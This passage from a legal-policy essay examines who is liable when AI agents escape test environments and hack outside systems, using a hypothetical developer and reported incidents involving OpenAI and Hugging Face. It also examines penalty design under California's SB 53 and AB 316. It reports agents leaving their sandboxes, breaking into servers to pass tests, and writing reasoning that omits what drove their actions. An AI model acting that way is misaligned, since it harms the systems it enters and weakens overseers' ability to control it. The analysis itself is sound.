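An investigator would start with the employees' messages and past conduct. In Thomas Butler's trial, prosecutors used his earlier shipments to show that he knew the export rules. Larkspur's records might similarly show that the engineer had closed such routes before other tests. But none of the three knew that the agent was inside the shipping company's computers, so none broke in intentionally. The state would have to try one of several doctrines that extend responsibility beyond the person who did the act.

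**Employer responsibility.** An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's criminal conviction because its staff had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. If Larkspur's test manager had ordered the break-in to help the company, her intent would count as Larkspur's. But the doctrine applies only if an employee committed the wrong. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that an AI system is not an employee and has no duties under tort law, so its developer is not automatically liable for what it does.

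The nonprofit LASST argued in its suit that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). But in law, "agent" normally means a person who has agreed to act for someone else. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Even if legislators extended employer responsibility to AI, a developer might not be liable for an agent that pursued its own goals, although such an agent would probably be more dangerous. Weil compares an AI agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if he breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Larkspur would be liable because its agent was trying to pass the test it had been given.

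**Collective knowledge.** In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time using several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report withdrawals of that size and did not. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, and a federal appeals court agreed, because companies divide information among their staff.

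Between them, Larkspur's employees knew that an agent with a history of trying to leave was about to run without safeguards near an open route to the internet. That is good evidence that the company was careless, and perhaps reckless. It does not show that the company knew about the break-in, because no employee knew about it. Courts are also wary of combining what several employees innocently knew into guilty knowledge on the company's part. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let the government use this method to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. The doctrine suits reporting duties better. If an engineer had seen the logs and a lawyer knew the reporting rule, a court could find that Larkspur knew both.

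Under the doctrine of **wilful blindness**, the Supreme Court treats a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) concerned a company that copied a competitor's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. David Geisen's jury at the Davis-Besse trial received a similar instruction on wilful blindness.

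If Larkspur's test manager suspected that a route to the internet was open and cancelled the network check to avoid a delay, a court could treat her as knowing about the route. Saying that she knew about the break-in would go a step further. The doctrine would fit much better if an alarm had gone off on 5 May and she had told her staff not to open the logs until the test was over.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses. He had delegated sanitation to others. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the responsible corporate officer doctrine because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. He was fined $250.

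A rule like this would let prosecutors charge Larkspur's chief executive even if he had never heard of the test, unless he could show that he was powerless to prevent the break-in. But the food safety law that Park violated required no proof of intent, and the doctrine does not remove that requirement from a hacking law. SB 53 creates no criminal offence and no penalty for executives. Prosecutors who accuse an executive of fraud must prove that person's own intent, and they failed to prove it against Boeing's Mark Forkner.

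### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The information obtained in the July attack is easy to identify because Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Intent is harder to show. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at Larkspur knew those facts on 4 May.

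Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act "as the statute exists today". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the opposing case at a Senate hearing. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack, they would read like an indictment that contained a confession. He is right about how serious the conduct was, but an employee who did those things would have had an intent that the law could attribute to OpenAI, and that element is missing when an AI agent did them.

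The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that a company could still be liable under the Act's clause on reckless damage if it deliberately turned off a model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. But the clause applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer and then recklessly causes damage. Even if Larkspur was reckless about damage, the state would have to prove intentional access. The firm also points out that victims can sue under the Act. The shipping company would also have to prove intent, however, and the section that lets it sue rules out claims for negligent software design.

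Repeated incidents strengthen the state's position. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly say it did not know what its model could do. The strength of this argument depends partly on how often incidents occur and how many runs the company does. Suppose Larkspur's agents had left the test environment in 2 of 500 earlier runs, or 0.4 per cent. An escape in any single new run would be unlikely, but if Larkspur did 1,000 more independent runs under the same conditions, the chance of at least one escape would be about 98 per cent.

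Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is practically certain of a result acts knowingly, so a prosecutor could argue that Larkspur knowingly caused an escape. Larkspur would reply that leaving a test environment is not the same as entering a particular company's computers. Courts also don't usually find that a builder knowingly killed a worker just because a death was statistically likely on a large project. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. According to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he thinks the company would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway. He called this recklessness, but it is closer to the Code's definition of knowledge.

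California's anti-hacking statute fits somewhat better because it also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes a computer to be accessed. LASST relied on that wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A company can cause access through a machine, but it still has to do so knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

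The state has been more cautious. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened could decide a hacking case. If staff saw that agents had escaped and let the testing continue, a court could find that OpenAI knowingly caused what followed, but if they missed the signs, the evidence supports only negligence.

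### What AB 316 changes

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law firm Baker Botts calls this ban "narrow but targeted". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

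Its effect on Larkspur would depend on the kind of case.

| Case against Larkspur | Effect of AB 316 | What the other side must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| The shipping company sues for negligence | Larkspur can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent acted on its own | Larkspur was careless, and its carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm |
| The shipping company sues under California's anti-hacking statute | The same | Larkspur knowingly caused the access, without permission |
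| A prosecutor brings a criminal hacking charge | Probably none, because the section concerns harm to a plaintiff | Larkspur had the required state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt |

The middle row shows the limit of LASST's argument. LASST combines AB 316 with the anti-hacking statute to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents did the hacking, not the company. But LASST must still prove that OpenAI knew about the hacking, and OpenAI can dispute that. AB 316 does not require courts to presume knowledge. It lets defendants argue about foreseeability, so its drafters evidently expected arguments about what a company could have known. Another problem for LASST is that AB 316 covers harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's computers were not hacked.

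The bill changed negligence law only modestly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that everyone in the state was already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Labor unions supported the bill, while TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

### Ayres and Balkin's proposal for agents without intentions

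In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin propose to stop looking for intent in an AI system. They worry that companies could escape any law that depends on intent by giving the work to software. They suggest courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, they would hold the people who design, maintain and use the AI to a standard of reasonableness.

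Contract law, for instance, already goes by what a reasonable person would think a party meant, whatever that party privately intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law asks about actual intent mainly to protect human freedom, which an AI program does not have. For example, the Supreme Court requires proof of a speaker's state of mind in criminal cases about threats because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things.

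The case against Larkspur would then depend on whether a reasonable developer would have closed the route to the internet before running this agent without safeguards. What the three employees separately knew would be enough to make that case strong, and nobody would have to prove that anyone foresaw the break-in at the shipping company.

Ayres and Balkin apply their idea only to defamation and copyright, and it is less clear how it would work for hacking. Their two methods can lead to different results. If the law presumed that the agent intended to break in and attributed that intent to Larkspur, the company would be liable however careful it had been. Under the reasonableness standard, Larkspur would not be liable if it had been careful. The second result conflicts with their principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI, because an employer is liable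 for an employee's break-in even if it hired and trained him carefully.

Another objection is that the penalty would fall on the company and its staff, who do have freedoms to lose. Researchers might avoid useful tests of dangerous models if an honest misjudgment could count as hacking. This is a strong objection to criminal punishment, because the public takes a conviction for hacking to mean that someone chose to break in. Courts also could not read "intentionally" as "carelessly" in an existing criminal statute, so a legislature would have to change the law. The objection is much weaker against civil penalties, because engineers who design bridges and medical devices already work under a duty of reasonable care.

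The standard also depends on courts being able to say what reasonable care requires. Weil stresses that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, and that they hold most of the evidence. He prefers to treat frontier AI companies like keepers of wild animals, who are liable for the harm their animals do even if they took care. A 2023 Senate bill cited by Ayres and Balkin offers a compromise. It would have made people liable for securities violations by their AI systems unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A similar hacking law would make Larkspur responsible for the break-in unless it had taken such steps. The law should require Larkspur to prove that it took them, because Larkspur has the records.

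Other scholars would keep the intent requirement and adapt it to AI systems. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would impose some legal duties on AI agents directly. If Larkspur's agent had a duty not to hack, breaching that duty could count as the wrongful act that employer responsibility requires and that is now missing.

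The economist Shruti Rajagopalan points out a difficulty with such ideas, which is that an AI agent may have no human officeholder whom a court could question, prosecute and replace. Nonhuman legal persons have acted through such officeholders for two thousand years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The difficulty matters most for agents with no identifiable operator. Larkspur has directors and a bank account, so a court can act against it without first deciding what its agent intended.

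### What a model's written reasoning can prove

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. Suppose the logs from 4 May contain the sentence "This server is outside the test, but it may hold the answers, so I will use it." If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would need little other evidence of the employee's intent.

What a model writes is weaker evidence because the text may not describe what produced the action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Models have changed since, but a court could not assume that a newer model's reasoning was complete without testing it. The text can also be evidence against intent. In one of Anthropic's July cases, the model had written that it was in a simulation. A person who sincerely believed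 that would have a good defense to a hacking charge, but nobody can cross-examine a model about its sincerity.

Experts could test whether the sentence mattered by running a preserved copy of the model many times from the same point, sometimes with the sentence changed or removed. If the agent entered the server in 60 per cent of runs with the sentence and 58 per cent without it, the sentence had very little effect. If the rate fell from 60 to 5 per cent, the sentence probably helped to produce the act. Even then, the experts would have shown only how the model behaves when its text changes. There is no accepted test for whether a model has intentions as people do, and judges don't need one under current law, because no hacking statute makes a model's own intent an element of the offence.

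The reasoning is much more useful as evidence about people. If Larkspur's monitoring system flagged the sentence at 10:14 on 4 May and an engineer opened the alert at 10:20, the log would show what he knew and when. If he then let the agent run for two more days, the state could show that a person knew about the intrusion and allowed it to continue. Larkspur probably could not keep the log out of a California court as hearsay, because the state's supreme court held in 2014, in a red-light camera case, that a machine's output is not a person's statement.

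Relying too heavily on such logs carries a risk. A developer that expected prosecutors to quote its models' reasoning might delete that reasoning sooner or train the models to write blander text, which would leave its own monitors with less information.

### Does a rule based on knowledge punish honest developers?

The same problem affects everything a developer publishes about danger. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's past warnings as evidence that it could have foreseen the July attack.

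Suppose Larkspur publishes that its agents left the test environment in 2 of 500 runs, while a rival never checks. Both companies then have a break-in. If the penalty depends on actual knowledge, the state can prove its case against Larkspur from a document on the company's website, but may have no case against the rival. A lawyer who saw this would advise the next client to test less, or at least to write less down.

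The law punishes a company for going ahead in spite of a risk, so if Larkspur published its finding and ran no further tests until it had closed the route to the internet, the publication would help its defense. But some risk will remain after any repair, and a developer that has publicly described that risk is still easier to sue than one that has not looked for it.

Legislators could require tests so that developers no longer benefit from not knowing how their agents behave. If every developer had to measure how often its agents tried to leave a test environment, a developer could not stay ignorant without committing a separate breach. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of the riskiest models to test them, whereas SB 53 leaves each developer to decide what to assess. The law also has to specify the test, or a company that fears the result will design an easy one.

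They could also hold a company liable for what it should have known. The rival would then have to explain why it never checked for a problem that its competitors had reported. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability because the exact way its agent caused harm was new or obscure. On this view, Larkspur only had to foresee that an agent with hacking skills might get out and hack somebody, not which weakness it would use or whose computers it would enter. The Straits Times reported that Calo thinks this kind of foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". A developer's candid reports would still make the state's work easier, but a developer could no longer defend itself by staying silent.

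The remaining option is to protect the reports. Aviation regulators waive penalties for some people and companies that report their own mistakes. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure instead keeps a company's required report out of court but leaves the company's underlying records open to investigators. A similar rule for AI would stop the state from using Larkspur's incident report to prove what the company knew, though the state could still use the logs and question the engineers.

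This protection should be narrow. It should not cover statements to customers, because the state needs those to prove deception, and a company should not be able to make an embarrassing email unusable as evidence by attaching it to a report. A company should also lose the protection if it runs the same test again without fixing the cause of the problem it reported, because the state would then be punishing the decision to repeat the test. Required tests and a should-have-known standard would do more than this protection in civil cases, since they put pressure on developers that say nothing. For criminal charges, prosecutors should still have to prove what somebody actually knew.

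## How large must a penalty be to change a developer's conduct?

A company that weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule only if breaking it costs more on average than it brings in. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. If p is the chance of a penalty, F its size and G the gain from the breach, the penalty deters when p × F > G.

Suppose Larkspur has revenue of $70 billion a year and can release a model two weeks early by skipping a safeguard that its framework requires. The early release raises its revenue by 5 per cent for those two weeks, a gain of about $135 million. If the state has a one-in-four chance of discovering the breach and winning its case, the penalty must exceed about $540 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. At SB 53's ceiling of $1 million per violation, the attorney general would have to prove about 540 violations, but skipping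 one safeguard before one release may count as only one violation.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to cancel the gain | Violations needed at SB 53's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1.35 billion | 1,350 |
| 25 per cent | $540 million | 540 |
| 50 per cent | $270 million | 270 |
| 90 per cent | $150 million | 150 |

Better enforcement can therefore replace part of a fine. California's Department of Justice estimated that enforcing an earlier version of SB 53 would require eight staff and about $2 million a year (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). A second team of that size would cost very little compared with the sums in the table, although nobody knows how much it would raise the chance of proving a breach.

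Delay increases the penalty needed. If Larkspur expects to pay three years after the breach and discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, the $540 million penalty must rise to about $720 million. Lost customers and bad publicity also deter breaches, so the penalty can be somewhat smaller if the public is likely to hear about the case.

Duties that cost little to meet need much smaller penalties. If filing an incident report on time costs Larkspur $20,000 in staff time, a one-in-four chance of paying $1 million is more than enough to make it file on time. SB 53's maximum penalty is high enough to deter late reports, but far too low to stop a company of this size from skipping a safeguard when skipping it is profitable.

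### The number of violations decides the total

California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation in its case against OpenAI. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, they would together owe $400,000. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, 80 violations would total $80 million, but most of these incidents probably fall outside that Act's narrow categories.

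The total could be much larger if the judge counted misleading statements instead of incidents. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so judges decide case by case. In the leading recent example, Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold surgical mesh without properly disclosing its risks. According to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, the trial judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of almost $344 million.

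The judge counted each deceptive instruction leaflet and marketing communication as a violation, because each one was meant to produce sales. Ethicon wanted him to count days instead, or to use the rate at which patients needed further surgery. The California Court of Appeal upheld the judge's method in *California v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), but struck out nearly $42 million for conversations on sales visits, at sponsored meals and at health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what Ethicon's staff had said. The other $302 million stood, as Mealey's *Panel Strikes $42M From Nearly $344M Verdict Against J&J* (2022) reported.

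Courts can limit how many violations they count. In a 1979 case about a property advertisement, another California court refused to count every copy of a newspaper as a violation, because a single advertisement in the Los Angeles Times could then have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each statute. Judges can also set a low penalty per violation when the count is high. In a case against Ashford University, the trial judge set the penalty at $9 for each misleading sales call, which still came to $22 million, according to Severson & Werson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC*. The appeal court found that he had wrongly included some of the calls.

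Suppose Larkspur emails 216,000 customers to say that it never skips a safeguard. If the state proves that the claim was misleading and the judge imposes $2,500 for each email, Larkspur owes $540 million, the sum needed in the first example. If Larkspur skips the safeguard but makes no claims about it, the same law might produce a penalty of a few thousand dollars. Counting each communication as a violation can produce a large penalty under a weak statute, but it punishes the advertising much more than the danger, and a cautious company might respond by saying less about safety.

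Companies also complain that they can't predict how many violations a court will count. Johnson & Johnson (2022) asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether Ethicon had fair notice that it could owe hundreds of millions of dollars for materials that the state had not shown to have reached consumers. The American Tort Reform Association (ATRA), a business-backed group, supported the request. According to ATRA's *Brief Calls on SCOTUS to Review Near Limitless Per Violation Civil Penalties*, the trial judge estimated how many printed items Ethicon had ordered for California and counted them whether or not anyone received or read them. The Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The complaint still has some merit, and legislators could address it by defining a violation in the statute, for instance as each model released without a required test.

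### What California gave up when it cut the maximum

SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, but the $10 million had applied only to the worst repeat offenders. The July 2025 draft had three penalty tiers, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* explains.

| Violation in the July draft | Maximum in the draft | Maximum in the final law |
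|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, or nothing if it was a first violation and the developer corrected it within 30 days of notice | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million the first time, $10 million after that | $1 million |

The final law therefore lowered the maximum penalty for a company that knowingly endangers people a second time, and raised it a hundredfold for an honest clerical mistake. The committee gave publishing a report late as an example of a lowest-tier violation, so under the draft Larkspur would have paid nothing for its late report if that had been its first violation in that tier.

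Legislators made the September changes to meet the opposition's concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). But the business groups' complaint about paying $1 million for a paperwork error applies more strongly to the final law than to the draft.

The argument for a higher ceiling is that the companies are now too rich for $1 million to matter. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used in training. A developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have paid up to 10 per cent of that cost for a first offence and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If the computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. California would have done better to keep the draft's tiers and raise the top one.

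### Penalties that grow with revenue

The EU caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so the maximum rises as a company grows. For Larkspur it would be $2.1 billion, almost four times the $540 million needed to deter the company from skipping the safeguard. The European Commission might impose much less.

A ceiling set as a percentage of revenue depends on which revenue figure is used. AI companies often publicise a run rate, which multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12 and is normally unaudited. The AI Act uses turnover in the previous financial year. If Larkspur's run rate were $70 billion but its turnover in that year were only $30 billion, the ceiling would be $900 million. That would still be enough in this example, but a fast-growing company's ceiling is always based on less revenue than it currently earns.

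California's Unfair Competition Law lets judges consider, among other factors, a defendant's assets and net worth when setting a penalty, as well as how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was. But the penalty can't exceed $2,500 per violation, however rich the company is.

### Why a fine cannot answer for a catastrophe

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose Larkspur is worth $100 billion, and skipping the safeguard creates a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The average cost to the public is $1 billion. Even if a court held Larkspur liable for all the damage, the company could lose only its $100 billion, an average cost of $100 million. It would still come out $35 million ahead by skipping the safeguard. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

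Raising the fine for the accident doesn't help, because Larkspur couldn't pay it. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since an insurer would charge a developer more for careless testing. But insurers also have limited funds and little data for setting premiums, and money paid after an accident can't bring back the people it killed.

The state can avoid this problem by penalising the skipped safeguard itself, whether or not an accident follows. Larkspur can afford a $540 million fine, and the state can collect it before anyone dies. This is the best reason to require specific precautions and to base penalties on the danger a breach created, not only on the damage it did. But if investigators rarely discover skipped safeguards, the fine needed to deter violations soon exceeds what any company could pay. Legislators therefore also need ways to stop a dangerous project before it causes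 harm.

### Other remedies

| Remedy | Speed | What the state has to prove | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Weeks or months for a preliminary order, often years for a final one | For a preliminary order, that it will probably win and that waiting would do harm; for a final one, its whole case | Moderate, since a judge can change the order but can't give back lost time |
| Disgorgement | Years | The breach, and which profits came from it | Low, since a court can return the money |
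| Suspension of training or release | Days, if an agency has the power | Whatever the statute requires, perhaps only good grounds to suspect serious danger | High, since the company loses sales and users lose a product |
| Outside monitor | Months | Nothing if the company agrees to one; otherwise usually a breach | Low, mostly fees and distraction |
| Personal liability | Years | Usually what the executive knew or did | High for the person accused |

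Judges can combine injunctions with penalties. In a public nuisance and tenant protection case over unsafe rental housing in Oakland, a trial judge issued a five-year injunction and awarded nearly $4 million in civil penalties, according to the California Court of Appeal's *The People v. DODG Corp* (2024). The plaintiffs sued in 2019. A developer could train several generations of models before a case of that length ended, so a preliminary injunction matters more in AI than in housing.

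How soon an injunction takes effect also depends on its wording. In California, an appeal generally suspends an order to do something, but not an order to stop doing something. If a judge ordered OpenAI to build the monitoring systems that California wants, the order might have no effect until any appeal ended. An order not to test hacking agents until those systems were running could apply immediately.

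Disgorgement is a weak deterrent by itself because it takes away only the gain. If Larkspur has a one-in-four chance of having to return $135 million, its average loss is about $34 million, so the breach is still profitable. The criminal penalty in Boeing's 2021 agreement had the same flaw. A stronger version would also take away the product. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. An AI developer would have much more to lose if a court could order it to delete a frontier model, but such an order would be hard to justify if the developer could make the model safe.

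A suspension hurts a large developer quickly. If holding back the new model costs Larkspur 5 per cent of its revenue, an eight-week suspension costs about $540 million, as much as the fine in the first example. The state wouldn't have to count violations or wait for a final judgment. But if the agency is wrong, Larkspur can't recover those eight weeks, and halting a project can halt research on making the model safer. A sensible statute would let an agency impose a short suspension on limited evidence, but require it to prove more at a hearing within, say, two weeks if it wanted an extension.

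An outside monitor makes a company's later breaches easier to find, though it does little to punish the company. If a monitor raised the chance of a penalty from 25 to 75 per cent, the fine needed to deter Larkspur would fall from $540 million to $180 million. The monitor would have this effect only if it could report to the state without the company's approval.

Personal liability addresses another weakness of fines, which is that shareholders pay them, often after the manager who skipped the safeguard has collected a bonus and left. Claims like Florida's against Sam Altman are hard to prove, but legislators could make such cases easier to prove by requiring a named executive to certify, before each release, that the promised safeguards were in place. The state would then have to show only that the executive signed without checking. The law would also need to stop the company from reimbursing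 the executive for the penalty, or shareholders would still pay.

### The case against heavy penalties

The most serious objection is that a heavy penalty gives companies a reason to hide their breaches. Suppose Larkspur discovers that it skipped the safeguard by accident, and outsiders have only a 10 per cent chance of finding out. Reporting the breach would cost $540 million, while staying silent would cost $54 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the state would have to cut the penalty for self-reported breaches by more than 90 per cent, or raise the penalty for hidden ones above $5.4 billion.

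Companies sometimes hide things from regulators. Uber concealed a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. It later paid the states $148 million, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing the agency. The case doesn't show that bigger fines make concealment more common, but if OpenAI had expected to pay $1 million for each loss of control it reported to California, it would probably have thought much harder about what to include. The risk of concealment is a good reason to give large discounts for prompt reports, but a weak reason to keep the maximum penalty low, because a discount from $1 million is worth very little to Larkspur.

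Heavy penalties may also lead companies to produce documents that protect them in court without making anyone safer. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group with an interest in the outcome, predicted that SB 53 would make developers spend time on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Better evidence comes from medicine. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that when American states limited malpractice liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent without a substantial rise in deaths or complications. Some of the care had apparently protected doctors more than patients. AI developers could react in the same way to a vague duty with a large penalty. A specific duty would give them less reason to, because a company that can show it ran the required test doesn't need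 extra paperwork to defend itself.

The third objection is that penalties help rivals the law doesn't reach. Chamber of Progress argued that uncertainty about liability could push AI development out of California or abroad. A foreign company that releases its model's weights for free may have no assets in California to pay a fine, and a small company may fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. But a company that moved its office to another state would probably still be subject to the law if it kept selling to Californians, and leaving such a large market would cost far more than complying.

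A company that follows the rules pays no penalty, however high the maximum, unless a court makes a mistake. Its disadvantage is the cost of the safeguard, which for Larkspur is $135 million, or about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. That could still matter in a close race, particularly if several such safeguards delayed every release. Legislators who worry about foreign rivals should therefore look first at how long each safeguard takes, because lowering the penalty would mainly help companies that skip safeguards.
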